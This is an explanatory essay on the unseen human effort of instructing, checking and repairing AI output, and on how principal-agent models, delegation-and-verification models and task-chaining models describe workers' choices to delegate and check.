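# Human effort in AI-assisted work: its costs, why it goes unobserved, and how economists model it

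## What people still do when AI does the task

Delegating a task to an AI system means having the system do it while a person stays responsible for it. A programmer delegates when she submits a coding assistant's function under her own name, and so does a doctor when he signs consultation notes that software drafted. In both cases, someone still has to tell the system what to do, check its output for mistakes and correct them. This work takes time and attention, but the employer or client who pays for it usually sees only the finished product. Economists modeled this kind of situation in the 1970s for insurance and hired managers, and since 2025 several research groups have applied those models to people who work with AI.

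In medicine, finance and law, the person who did a task used to be the one responsible for it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) starts from the observation that AI can now do the task while the person remains responsible.

### The work left over from one market report

Suppose a consulting firm has promised a client a report on the market for electric delivery vans in Spain, and an analyst there has an AI system draft it. The system takes a few minutes, but the analyst's own work takes much longer and begins before the system starts drafting.

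The analyst first has to state the task. "Write a report on electric vans in Spain" leaves open which years to cover, whether leased vans count, and whether the client wants registrations or sales. The system will settle whatever she leaves open. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how such delegation fails, makes the general point that vague instructions give an AI system more discretion over how it does the work, and that the result can pass the developer's own evaluations and still fail the user, often in ways the user finds hard to notice. Writing a good instruction takes expertise as well as time, because the analyst must know the van market well enough to see which details to specify.

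Then she waits or supervises. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring. The analyst could watch every search the system runs, check it every ten minutes, or have it stop and ask when it cannot find a figure. Watching everything uses up most of the time she hoped to save. If she uses several AI systems, she also has to divide the job and the budget among them. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) compare this role to a manager's. They mention colleagues who spent research budgets alarmingly fast, and one student who accidentally used up a whole course's allowance of tokens (the units of text by which AI companies bill). Usage caps prevent this, but they can also cut the system off halfway through an answer, wasting the money spent on that answer.

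Checking comes next. It has no natural stopping point, and each further step takes more effort than the last. A misplaced decimal takes seconds to spot, but discovering that one year's total includes passenger vans may take a call to the statistics office. More generally, Huang and colleagues write that the first minutes of checking catch the obvious errors, while going deeper requires recomputing results independently, comparing them with outside sources or consulting an expert.

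Checking is also dull, and it gets duller as the AI system improves. If one figure in fifty is wrong, an analyst who checks fifty figures will find on average that forty-nine are right, but she has to read the last as carefully as the first. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a report of three user studies, participants reviewed the record of an AI system's steps and missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. A redesigned display, which set out the task's requirements and the system's assumptions, helped them find errors faster. It also made them more confident but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

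When the analyst finds an error, she has to repair it. Huang and colleagues assume in their basic model that she redoes the whole task herself, with as much effort as if she had done it by hand from the start. That is sometimes too pessimistic, since a wrong date takes only a moment to fix. But if the market size is wrong, she also has to correct the growth rate, the forecast and the summary that depend on it. She is also less familiar with the output than if she had produced it herself. Had she written the forecast, for example, she would remember why she chose its assumptions. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a catalogue of ways to divide work between people and AI systems, lists disengagement from the output as the drawback of delegating.

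Last, she is responsible for the result. This takes no time when she sends the report. But if the client builds a depot because of a bad forecast, the client will call her, and she will bear part of the loss, such as a lost bonus, a lost client or an unpleasant month. Her share of the loss may be smaller than the firm's, so the firm may want her to check more than she has reason to.

### Who fails to see this effort

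If every figure in the analyst's report is right, her manager can't tell from the report whether she spent four hours tracing the figures to their sources or forwarded the draft unread and got lucky. Huang and colleagues treat this as the normal case, in which institutions judge workers by outcomes and ignore the workflow behind them.

The client is even further removed from the work. Competent reports by a person and by an AI system can look much alike, so the client often cannot tell whether anyone used AI. Disclosing the use of AI would help less than it might seem, because the client still would not know whether anyone had checked the report.

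Labour productivity statistics divide output by hours worked, but do not show how those hours are spent. If a report used to take ten paid hours and now takes six, four of them spent on checking, the statistics record the drop from ten to six but not the four hours of checking. If an analyst does the checking unpaid at home, and her employer reports only paid hours, measured productivity rises by more than true productivity does.

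Firms could record some of this effort, though not all of it. No one can observe how closely the analyst attends to a table, but a firm could log how long she had the source open, which figures she looked up and what she changed. *HAIF* (2026) proposes a framework for teams of people and AI systems that includes roughly this kind of record-keeping. Teams would keep a register of what they delegate, set aside working capacity for validation, and record error rates, error types, review time and false acceptances, which are faulty outputs that a reviewer let through. False acceptances take the most work to measure, because somebody has to recheck what the reviewer approved. Review time is easy to log but is weak evidence of effort, since a document can be open while its reader thinks about something else.

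Employers had trouble observing workers' effort long before AI. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) noted that fully observing what a worker does is generally "either impossible or prohibitively costly", and asked what an employer can do with imperfect information.

### Principal and agent

The vocabulary that Holmström and others developed is easiest to learn from an example without AI. One of his examples is a machine repairman, whose effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. The numbers that follow are invented.

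A factory owner wants a repairman to service her machine. She is the principal, who wants the work done, and he is the agent, who does it. Careful service costs him $30 in time and trouble, and careless service costs him nothing. The machine gets through the month with probability 0.9 after careful service and 0.6 after careless service. His outside option is the $30 he can make elsewhere if he turns the job down. The owner sees only whether the machine is running.

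If she could watch him, she would pay $60 for careful service, $30 for the effort and $30 to match the outside option. But she can't, and if she pays him a flat $60, he is better off being careless. This is moral hazard, the incentive problem that arises when a worker would rather avoid effort and whoever pays can't see whether he made it. In *Moral Hazard*, a survey of these models, Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2016) repeat the story that nineteenth-century fire insurers coined the term to separate careless policyholders from physical hazards such as lightning. They say moral hazard exists when the effort can't be verified in court. By that test, a manager who suspects that the analyst skipped the checking but can't prove it is hardly better off than one who suspects nothing.

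So the owner pays by results. Care raises the chance that the machine runs by 0.3 and costs the repairman $30, so he must receive at least $100 more when it runs than when it breaks (0.3 × 100 = 30). Assume that he takes care when the expected gain exactly equals the cost. If the owner may fine him, she can pay $70 when the machine runs and charge him $30 when it breaks. Her expected payment is then 0.9 × 70 − 0.1 × 30 = $60, the same as if she could watch him.

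Employers can seldom fine their workers, though. Limited liability is the rule that pay cannot fall below zero. Under it, the owner pays the repairman $100 if the machine runs and nothing if it is broken, so her expected payment rises to 0.9 × $100 = $90. The extra $30 is a rent, which is pay above what the repairman needs to accept the job. She pays it to keep his effort up.

The rent also affects whether careful service happens. The owner must now pay $60 more for careful service than for careless service (a flat $30, to match the outside option), although $30 would compensate the repairman for the extra effort. If a month of running is worth $150 to her, care is worth 0.3 × $150 = $45. That is more than the $30 but less than the $60, so she will not pay for it.

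Holmström's 1979 model relies instead on the agent's dislike of risk. Machines sometimes break even after good service, so paying the repairman by results exposes him to bad luck, and the owner has to compensate him for bearing that risk. In the numerical case Holmström solves, the repairman makes half the effort he would make if the owner could observe him.

The same paper contains a more encouraging result, which Holmström calls the informativeness principle in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016). An additional signal helps the principal write a better contract if and only if it provides information about what the agent did that the outcome does not. Even a noisy signal can meet this condition. The firm's log of review time is therefore useful as long as analysts who check tend to keep their sources open longer than those who do not. But once pay depends on the log,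 every analyst has a reason to keep sources open even when not checking them. The lecture gives similar examples, including managers at Wells Fargo who sold phony accounts to increase their bonuses.

Many reports pass through several hands, which weakens each person's incentive to check them. If two partners split their firm's revenue equally, a check that takes $60 worth of effort and saves the firm $100 brings whoever does it only $50, so neither partner does it. Holmstrom (1982) analysed this free riding in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, and Border (2004) gives a full proof of the central theorem in a set of lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams*. If the members of a team observe only their total output and divide all of it among themselves, no rule for dividing it will lead each of them to make the efficient effort. Because nobody knows who shirked, a rule that deterred every member would have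 to cut everyone's pay when output fell, and those cuts would add up to more than the output lost. An outside principal can solve this by paying each member a bonus when output reaches the target and keeping the money when it does not.

### How accurate is checked output?

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, put AI-assisted work into these terms. Their principal hands out tasks, and their agents are people who complete the tasks with an AI assistant at hand. The setting needs four symbols:

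- *p*, the AI error rate: the probability that the AI's output on a task is wrong.
- *e*, checking effort: the time and attention a person spends looking for errors in AI output, on a scale from 0 (she submits the draft unread) to 1.
- *c(e)*, effort cost: what that checking costs the person who does it. It rises with *e*, and more steeply at higher levels of *e*.
- *D(e)*, detection probability: the chance that effort *e* finds an AI error, given that there is one. It also rises with *e*, but by less and less.

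A person who makes no effort finds no errors, so D(0) = 0. Yin and colleagues assume that full effort finds every error. Huang and colleagues use curves in which detection approaches certainty as effort rises but never reaches it, which seems more realistic.

The final output is wrong only if two things happen together. The AI has to make an error, which has probability *p*, and the person has to miss it, which has probability 1 − D(e) once the error is there. Multiplying the two gives p(1 − D(e)), and the accuracy of the final output is the remainder:

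accuracy = 1 − p(1 − D(e))

The formula rests on two assumptions: the person corrects every error she finds, and she never spoils a correct output. Huang and colleagues relax the first by letting her own second attempt sometimes fail. Accuracy then becomes 1 − p + p × D(e) × r, where *r* is the chance that her second attempt succeeds.

If an AI system gets 2% of its tasks wrong (p = 0.02) and nobody checks its work, 98% of the final outputs are right. If a person checks hard enough to find four errors in five (D = 0.8), accuracy rises to 1 − 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.996, or 99.6%. Removing four-fifths of the errors therefore raises the share of correct outputs by 1.6 percentage points. With r = 0.75, a value that Huang and colleagues use for illustration, accuracy would be 99.2%.

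A manager can learn very little from a difference of that size. Suppose he thinks the analyst is equally likely to check at this level or not at all, and then learns that one of her outputs was correct. Correct output is 0.996/0.98 = 1.016 times as likely from an analyst who checks, so his estimate that she checks rises from 50% to 50.4%. He would learn far more from a wrong output, which is five times as likely from an analyst who does not check and would lower his estimate to about 17%. But even an analyst who does not check produces only one wrong output in fifty, and a better AI system would make them rarer still. Because this evidence is so scarce, pay based only on accuracy must grow without bound to sustain a fixed effort as AI errors become rare, a result known as incentive collapse.

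More observations help. After fifty correct outputs in a row, the manager's estimate reaches about 69%. Those fifty could be a year of weekly reports, or they could be fifty figures in the report on Spanish vans, each with an independent 2% chance of error if unchecked. In the second case, an unchecked report is free of errors only 36% of the time, and a checked one 82% of the time. But to use this difference, the manager would have to find out whether all fifty figures are right, which is the work he was paying the analyst to do.

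## How a worker chooses whether to delegate and check

The accuracy formula treats checking effort *e* as fixed, but the analyst chooses it, and her manager can't see what she chose. Huang and colleagues model this choice together with the earlier choice of whether to give the task to the AI system. The worker in their model knows how accurate the system is, makes no reasoning errors and does what is best for herself, but the firm can still end up worse off than if she had never had the system.

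### What the worker weighs

The model needs three more symbols:

- *d*: the probability that she delegates the task, from 0 (she always works by hand) to 1.
- *m*: what the task costs her, in time and trouble, when she does it by hand.
- *S*: her stakes, meaning what she gains from a correct result plus what she loses from a wrong one.

In this model *r*, the chance that her second attempt succeeds, is also her accuracy when she works by hand from the start. Combining manual work with the earlier accuracy formula for delegated work gives

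success = (1 − d) × r + d × [1 − p + p × D(e) × r]

Delegation costs her the checking, plus a second attempt whenever she finds an error:

cost = (1 − d) × m + d × [c(e) + p × D(e) × m]

The paper also has a term for the cost of running the AI, which it sets to zero in its examples. Her payoff is then

payoff = S × success − (loss from a wrong result) − cost

The institution that employs her has a payoff of the same form but with different values. It usually has more at stake in each task than she does, and it bears only part of the cost of her effort. Huang and colleagues define a worker's quality as the institution's payoff from what she chooses to do. Two people equally skilled at the task can therefore differ in quality if only one of them checks the AI's output.

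### A worked case

In the paper's default case, the worker is right 75% of the time by hand and the AI 65% of the time, so r = 0.75 and p = 0.35. She gains 8 from a correct result and loses 6 from a wrong one, so her stakes are 14. The institution gains 14 or loses 12, so its stakes are 26, and it bears 0.3 of her costs. Checking costs her *e*, and her chance of finding an error is

D(e) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αe)

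where α measures how good she is at checking. The paper lets the manual cost vary, and this example sets it at 2.5. The units are arbitrary. The paper shows its results mostly as maps, and the figures that follow come from putting these numbers into its formulas.

If she works by hand, her payoff is 14 × 0.75 − 6 − 2.5 = 2.0, and the institution's is 26 × 0.75 − 12 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 6.75. If she delegates and checks nothing, her payoff is 14 × 0.65 − 6 = 3.1, and the institution's is 26 × 0.65 − 12 = 4.9. She gains 1.1 because avoiding the work is worth more to her than the ten percentage points of accuracy she gives up. The institution loses 1.85 because the lower accuracy reduces its payoff by 2.6, while it saves only 0.75 in labour.

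Whether she checks depends on how much she gains from finding an error. Redoing a faulty task brings her 14 × 0.75 = 10.5 in expected stakes and costs 2.5, a net gain of 8. The AI is wrong 35% of the time, so finding every error would be worth 0.35 × 8 = 2.8 per task. Her probability of detecting an error initially rises with effort at a rate of 2α. For a poor checker with α = 0.1, each unit of effort therefore returns at most 2.8 × 0.2 = 0.56 but costs 1, so she doesn't check at all.

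For a good checker with α = 1, the first bit of effort returns 5.6 per unit. The return then falls as she goes on, and she stops when it equals the cost:

5.6/(1 + 2e)² = 1, so e = (√5.6 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.68

At that effort, she finds 58% of the AI's errors. Accuracy is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.577 × 0.75 ≈ 0.80, which is higher than she or the AI achieves alone. Her cost is 0.68 for checking and 0.51 for expected repairs, or 1.19 in total.

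| | By hand | Delegated, α = 0.1 | Delegated, α = 0.25 | Delegated, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking effort | – | 0 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Share of AI errors found | – | 0% | 15% | 58% |
| Accuracy of final output | 75% | 65% | 69% | 80% |
| Cost to the worker | 2.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.19 |
| Worker's payoff | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.17 | 4.03 |
| Institution's payoff | 6.75 | 4.9 | 5.81 | 8.48 |

With α = 1, the worker gains 2.03 over working by hand and the institution gains 1.73. In the column for α = 0.25, the worker puts effort into checking and finds about one error in seven, but the institution would still be better off if she had done the task herself. With these numbers, the institution breaks even only when α reaches about 0.37 and she finds 31% of the errors.

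The good checker also stops sooner than the institution would like. If she raised her effort from 0.68 to 1, the institution would gain another 0.49 and she would lose only 0.07. Paying her a little for the extra effort could make both better off, but the institution would have to know whether she had made it.

### Why she switches all at once

For any given checking effort, the worker's payoff is linear in *d*, the share of tasks she delegates. It equals her payoff from working by hand plus *d* times her gain from delegating. She should therefore delegate all her tasks if the gain is positive and none if it is negative. A tiny change that turns a small loss into a small gain moves her from delegating nothing to delegating everything.

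Suppose a second analyst is faster, and writing such a report by hand reduces her payoff by only 1.0. Delegating without checking would save her that 1.0 but lose her 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 in expected stakes, so she delegates only if checking recovers at least 0.4, which happens when α reaches about 0.352. She writes every report herself when her α is just below this value, and delegates every report and checks at an effort of about 0.75 when it is just above. Her own payoff barely changes at the switch, but the slight improvement in her checking lowers accuracy from 75% to 74.1% and loses the institution about 0.2 per report.

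*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a simpler version of this choice, without checking. A person either accepts the AI's answer or solves the problem herself at a fixed effort cost. If a correct answer is worth 1 to her, she solves the problem only when her advantage in accuracy exceeds that cost. She may therefore follow an AI that she knows is less accurate than she is.

The jump from delegating nothing to delegating everything comes from the straight line, which is a modelling assumption. Huang and colleagues relax it by adding a cost of 0.1 × d² for fitting AI into one's work. A worker whose gain from delegating is 0.1 then delegates half her tasks, and one whose gain is 0.2 or more delegates all of them. The poor checker in the worked case has a gain of 1.1, so she still delegates everything. With this extension, the share of tasks delegated rises steeply with the gain instead of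 jumping for workers near the boundary, and the other workers' choices stay the same.

Checking effort rises smoothly from zero in the default case, because the first few minutes of checking are the most productive. That isn't true of all work. Reading half of a legal argument, for example, may reveal nothing about whether it holds together. Huang and colleagues also model this kind of work, using the detection curve D(e) = 1 − exp(−αe²), where a worker who makes very little effort finds almost nothing. With this curve, the worker with a manual cost of 2.5 jumps from no effort to full effort when α reaches about 0.44.

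### Who gains and who loses

In this model, having the AI never makes the worker worse off, since she can always ignore it, but it can make the institution worse off. Huang and colleagues call the cause rational over-delegation, in which a worker delegates because it is best for her, although the institution would be better off if she worked by hand. This can happen without any bias or misplaced trust on her part. With the default numbers, a worker who checks nothing prefers to delegate whenever the effort of doing the task by hand is above 1.4. The institution would prefer that she delegate only if that effort were above 8.7, and the paper's scale stops at 5.

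How well a worker checks AI output largely determines whether the institution gains from giving her an AI system. The paper sets a minimum standard of 6.4 for the institution's payoff. The analyst with a manual cost of 2.5 meets this standard by hand, with 6.75, but if she is a poor checker, access to AI lowers the payoff to 4.9. A slower colleague with a manual cost of 4 falls short by hand, with 6.3, but reaches about 8.1 with AI if she is a good checker (α = 1). If the faster worker checks poorly and the slower one checks well, AI makes the slower one the better hire, and an employer who still hires for speed at the task will choose badly.

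Improving an AI system's accuracy can hurt the institution before it helps. When the AI is right 55% of the time, the poor checker with a manual cost of 2.5 does the work herself, and the institution gets 6.75. When the AI is right 60% of the time, she delegates without checking, and the institution gets 26 × 0.60 − 12 = 3.6. She switches at an accuracy of about 57%. Each improvement after that helps, but the institution doesn't get 6.75 again until the AI is right about 72% of the time.

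The institution therefore does worse than under manual work only over a limited range of AI accuracy, where the AI is accurate enough for the worker to delegate but still clearly less accurate than she is. Many current uses lie outside that range because the AI is at least as accurate as the person who would otherwise do the task, so the institution is better off than under manual work even if nobody checks the output. The institution can still want more checking than it gets. With the default stakes and a manual cost of 2.5, the good checker stops checking once the AI error rate falls below 6.25%, while the institution would want her to do some checking until the rate falls below 0.8%. At the 2% error rate of the earlier example, she would forward the report unread.

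Stronger incentives can also leave the institution worse off. Suppose it adds 1 to the worker's reward for a correct result and pays for it out of its own gain. The poor checker's stakes rise from 14 to 15, but delegating without checking is still her best choice. Accuracy stays at 65%, and the institution's payoff falls from 4.9 to 4.25 because it now pays a bonus for results it was already getting. To make her start checking, it would have to raise her stakes to about 22.4, which would cost it more than its original payoff of 4.9.

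The same bonus works well on someone close to the boundary. A worker with a manual cost of 1.45 and the same poor checking delegates when her stakes are 14 and returns to manual work when they are 15, which raises the institution's payoff from 4.9 to 6.3 even after the bonus. An employer who can't tell the two workers apart doesn't know whether the bonus will pay for itself. (A later section returns to incentive collapse, a deeper difficulty with pay for accuracy.)

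### One clinician's X-rays

Huang and colleagues show how to estimate the model's quantities from a set of chest X-ray readings. Clinicians read X-rays with and without the AI's predictions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. The researchers work through the figures for one clinician and 38 cases, counting a reading as correct only if it matches the experts' labels on all 14 conditions.

Of 38 X-ray cases, the clinician alone was right on 17 (44.7%), the AI alone on 14 (36.8%), and the clinician with the AI's predictions in view on 15 (39.5%). In the paper's model, the clinician began with the AI's 14 correct readings and added one by finding and repairing an error. From this the paper infers that the clinician used 90% of the maximum checking effort and found 9% of the AI's errors. It concludes that a clinician who checks this poorly would do better to read the X-rays without AI.

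The estimate of checking skill thus depends on a single case, and the estimate of time saved is no more reliable. The recorded time per case was longer with the AI than without it. Huang and colleagues assume that part of the recorded time was spent using the interface. Once they subtract an estimate of that part, the AI appears to cut the clinician's time by about a third. They also exclude the 4.9% of cases in which the clinician seems to have overridden a correct AI reading, because their model does not allow for that mistake. They present the exercise as an illustration of how to fit the model and do not claim to have tested it.

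With the fitted numbers, measured quality can rise even when accuracy falls. The paper lists an AI that is right on 43.2% of cases as one way to raise this clinician's quality to a higher standard. The paper's formulas imply that the clinician would stop checking such an AI and accept every reading. Accuracy would fall slightly, from 44.7% to 43.2%, and measured quality would rise only because of the time saved.

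The experiment behind these data also supports a different explanation. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, although information about the patient's context did. They attribute this to radiologists giving the AI's predictions too little weight and treating them as statistically independent of their own information. Huang and colleagues assume that clinicians don't make such errors. A clinician who gains little from AI may have decided that checking isn't worth the effort, or may be trying hard but reasoning badly, and the 38 cases cannot show which.

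Better incentives could change the first clinician's behaviour but would not teach the second how to weigh a prediction. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case to either a radiologist or the AI rather than to a radiologist assisted by AI.

### How much the assumptions matter

The worker in the basic model knows how often the AI is right. Huang and colleagues also consider a worker who believes the AI's accuracy is 70% when it is really 65%. She thinks delegating lowers her accuracy by five points instead of ten, so the manual cost above which she delegates without checking falls from 1.4 to 0.7. A fast worker with a manual cost of 1.0 and α = 0.1, who would have worked by hand, now delegates. She expects to gain 0.3 but loses 0.4, and the institution loses 2.3. Overconfidence in the AI also makes good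 checkers less careful. With α = 1 and a manual cost of 2.5, effort falls from 0.68 to 0.60.

Workers who underestimate the AI do the opposite. If they believe its accuracy is 60%, more of them keep working by hand, and the institution avoids some of the losses but misses some of the gains. Experts make both mistakes. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), 23 expert players in question-answering matches could choose when to use one of 16 AI systems. They missed 3.7% of their opportunities to accept a correct suggestion, and followed the AI when it misled them 1.5% of the time. These rates are low, and the teams did better than either the people or the AI systems alone. But when a player and the AI disagreed, the system's reported confidence was close to useless for telling which of them was right. A worker might therefore know the AI's average accuracy and still not know whether to trust it on a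 particular question.

Average accuracy also hides the fact that both AI systems and people do worse on hard tasks. In another extension, Huang and colleagues assume that as tasks get harder, both accuracies fall, the AI's faster than the worker's, and working by hand and checking both take more effort. They report that workers switch less abruptly on average, and that the institution still gains from some workers and loses from others. Under the formulas, the poor checker in the worked case delegates at every level of difficulty, and as tasks get harder, she gains more and the institution loses more. On the hardest tasks the institution loses 3.7, twice as much as in the default case.

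The assumption about repair is more fragile. In the model, a worker who finds an AI error is as accurate when she redoes the task as she is on any other. But the tasks the AI gets wrong may also be hard for her, especially if both work from the same evidence, as when a radiologist and an AI read the same X-ray. Suppose the good checker repairs only half of the errors she finds instead of three-quarters, while her overall accuracy by hand stays at 75%. Finding an error is now worth less to her, so her effort falls from 0.68 to 0.39, and the institution's gain of 1.73 becomes a loss of 0.09. A lower repair rate alone can therefore eliminate the model's main positive result, that strong checkers and AI together outperform either alone.

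Seeing the AI's answer first may lower her success further. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged the accuracy of statements with help from an AI fact-checker, on items where the model's confidence was low. The displays that helped them most when the AI was right also hurt them most when it was wrong, and brought no overall gain. Only the display that showed the evidence and search results without the AI's verdict avoided this. It raised accuracy from 61.5% to 79.3% on items the AI judged correctly and did not reduce it on items it judged incorrectly. The experiment measured final judgments and did not separate finding an error from repairing it, but it suggests that *r* depends partly on what the worker has seen before she tries again. A firm could change this through the design of its tools.

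Cheaper repairs have a smaller effect. If a repair costs 80% as much as doing the task manually, the good checker's effort rises only from 0.68 to 0.72, and the paper's map of who gains and who loses barely changes.

The model also covers only one task at a time and sets no limit on the worker's day. Huang and colleagues add a limit, an average budget of 0.6 per task for manual work and checking but not repairs. A worker with a manual cost of 1.0 and α = 0.1 would rather do everything by hand. With this budget she can do at most six tasks in ten by hand and must delegate the rest unchecked, and the institution loses 2.3 on each task she delegates. They count such cases as over-delegation too, although the worker has little choice and the institution causes its own loss if it sets the budget.

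AI may also increase the number of tasks, which a fixed budget per task leaves out. The good checker spends 1.19 on a delegated report that used to take her 2.5. If the firm responds by giving her three reports instead of one, and allows her no more total effort than before, she can put an effort of only 0.43 into each. Her accuracy falls from 80% to 77%, still above the 75% she achieved by hand, but she now sends out an average of 0.69 wrong reports in the same time, up from 0.25 when she worked by hand.

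*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that if AI triples the number of applications to a review agency while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. The paper argues that even well-motivated reviewers can examine only so much, and that having AI do the checking doesn't remove this limit, because a person must then verify the check. It also cites evidence that human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In Huang and colleagues' model, detection depends on the worker's effort and skill but not on how often the AI errs. If rarity itself makes errors harder to spot, the same effort will find a smaller share of them as AI improves.

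## How checking costs set the size of delegated work

The analyst also has to decide how much work the AI should do before she checks it. With the report on Spanish vans, she could check the AI's data, then its calculations, then its text. Or she could let it finish all three stages and check only the finished report. That saves her two checks, but an error at any stage then spoils the whole report.

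### One check for several steps

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model this decision, treating work as a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result herself. She can also join neighbouring AI steps into a chain, in which each output feeds the next step and she checks only the final output. If that output is wrong, she has the AI repeat the whole chain until it succeeds.

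Suppose the AI gets each step right with probability *a*, and each attempt costs her *t* minutes of instructing and checking. A chain of *n* steps succeeds only if every step does. If failures are independent, that has probability aⁿ, and something with probability aⁿ takes 1/aⁿ attempts on average. Therefore

expected human time = t/aⁿ

The product of the steps' success rates replaces aⁿ when those rates differ. The table applies the formula to three steps at 10 minutes per attempt.

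| Success rate per step | One chain of three | Chain of two, plus one step checked alone | Three separate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13.7 min | 23.5 min | 33.3 min |
| 0.7 | 29.2 min | 34.7 min | 42.9 min |
| 0.58 | 51.3 min | 47.0 min | 51.7 min |
| 0.5 | 80 min | 60 min | 60 min |

The single chain is much quicker than three separate checks when the AI is reliable, but slower when it is unreliable, because she keeps checking reports that went wrong somewhere. The two take equally long when a is about 0.58. A chain of two plus a separate check is quicker than either when a is between 0.5 and about 0.62.

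For a long job of many such steps, the formula gives a best chain length of about 1/(1 − a). At a = 0.9 she should check after every nine or ten steps, and at a = 0.99 after every 99 or 100. If the AI makes a tenth as many errors, she can hand over ten times as much between checks. At a = 0.9, checking this way instead of after every step cuts her time from 11.1 minutes per step to 2.9. But a chain of ten steps fails on about 65% of attempts, so if she follows the formula, most of the work she checks will be wrong.

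### Why AI may do a step that a person does better

Suppose the analyst can also do each of the three steps by hand in 15 minutes, and the AI's success rate is 0.65. Delegating a single step would take 10/0.65 = 15.4 minutes of her time, slightly longer than doing it herself. But delegating all three as a chain would take 36.4 minutes, compared with 45 by hand, so she should delegate them all even though she is faster at each step alone.

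Demirer and colleagues give a more extreme example with three unequal steps, timed in arbitrary units:

| | Time by hand | Time per AI attempt | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 25 | 25 | 0.95 |
| Middle step | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Last step | 8 | 4 | 0.9 |

The AI is bad at the middle step, which would take 3.5/0.3 = 11.7 with AI and only 6 by hand. If each step were assigned separately by which way is quicker, the person would do the first two and the total would be 35.4. Having the AI do all three in a chain, with one check at the end, takes 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6. The saving comes from the first step, which is slow to do and slow to check, but which the AI nearly always gets right. To avoid checking it, the person has to let the AI continue through the middle step to the last one, where a check takes only 4. Without the first step, she would do the middle one by hand.

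The order of the steps therefore matters as well as their difficulty. In another of the paper's examples, a workflow has two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that suit it badly. Each suitable step costs 8 by hand or 6 per AI attempt, and an attempt succeeds 70% of the time. If the suitable steps are apart, each would cost 6/0.7 = 8.6 with AI, so the person does the whole workflow by hand for 28. If they are side by side, AI can do both with a single check. The two steps then cost 12.2 together instead of 16, and the total falls to 24.2.

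Longer chains also make the gains from better AI uneven. In an example from Demirer and colleagues, the AI succeeds at an easy step with probability *a* and at a hard step with probability *a*¹¹. When *a* is below 0.5, the person does both steps by hand in 14 units of time. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, she delegates only the easy step, and her time falls slowly to 10.3. Above 0.92, she chains the two steps, and her time falls to 4 as *a* approaches 1, which is a larger saving than she got from the whole improvement between 0.5 and 0.92.

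### Three tests on real workflows

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues needed to know which steps AI does and the order of the steps. They took about 18,000 tasks in 872 occupations from O\*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of jobs. They counted a task as done by AI if it appeared in Anthropic's records of what people use its chatbot Claude for, and 13% of the tasks did. O\*NET lists tasks in no particular order, so the researchers had a language model order them. They also used 525 business processes whose steps practitioners had written down in order. For these steps, they took the AI labels from the most similar O\*NET tasks, and only 4% of steps got one.

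The model predicts that AI steps come in runs. The average run is 1.45 steps long in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes, both longer than when the researchers shuffled the steps at random. The runs are still short, since an average of 1.45 means that more than half of them are a single step.

A step should also be more likely to go to AI when its neighbours do. The researchers compared similar tasks in different occupations and found that a task was 11 percentage points more likely to be done by AI when a neighbouring task was. The difference shrinks to between 4 and 6 points when they compare only within families of occupations or within one type of activity. In these narrower comparisons, tasks two places away make no detectable difference, which fits with chains being short.

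Finally, workflows in which the steps suited to AI are scattered should use less AI than workflows in which they are grouped together. The evidence for this is mixed. In the business processes, one standard deviation more scatter goes with 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations less AI use, but in the occupations the estimates are close to zero and not statistically significant. Demirer and colleagues reported a significant effect for occupations too in the February version of their paper. There they measured scatter with a broader definition of suitable tasks than the one they used to control for the number of such tasks, so their scatter measure probably also reflected that number. In the October version they use one definition for both, and the effect for occupations disappears.

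None of these data show people checking AI's work. If Claude users often ask for help with two adjacent tasks, the requests for each task may come from different people who read every answer. Adjacent tasks also tend to be similar, so AI may be good at both. Demirer and colleagues describe their results as associations and do not claim that automating one step causes the next to be automated.

### What happens when checks are imperfect

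In the chain model, the person who checks the last output always knows whether it is right. Suppose instead that she catches four faulty outputs in five and never rejects a good one. In the example with the bad middle step, only 26% of attempts succeed, so about 37% of the work she accepts would be wrong. Her time would also fall from 15.6 to 9.9, because she would sometimes accept a faulty output instead of trying again. A firm that measured only her time would conclude that careless checking had made her more productive.

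Checking only the final report reduces accuracy less when the steps are reliable. At a = 0.9, someone who finds four faults in five gets 93.1% of three-step chains right this way, against 93.6% if she checks each step separately. But that assumes she is as good at finding an error in the finished report as in the step where it arose. The analyst who would notice passenger vans in a table of registrations may not notice them in a forecast built on that table. If she catches only half of the faulty reports when she reads just the final version, accuracy falls to 84%.

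Assuming that failures are independent can make the estimated time too high or too low. If whatever makes the AI fail at one step also makes it fail at the others, a chain succeeds more often than the formula predicts. If all three steps always succeeded or failed together, the chain would work 90% of the time instead of 73%, and the analyst would need 11.1 minutes instead of 13.7. But repeated attempts at the same job can take longer than the formula predicts, because an AI that misunderstood the job once may misunderstand it again. Suppose a chain succeeds on 80% of attempts at nine jobs in ten, but on only 9% of attempts at the tenth. The average is still 73%, but the expected time rises to 22.4 minutes, half of which is spent on the one hard job in ten. A sensible person would give up on that job and do it by hand, but the model leaves out that option once she has chosen a chain.

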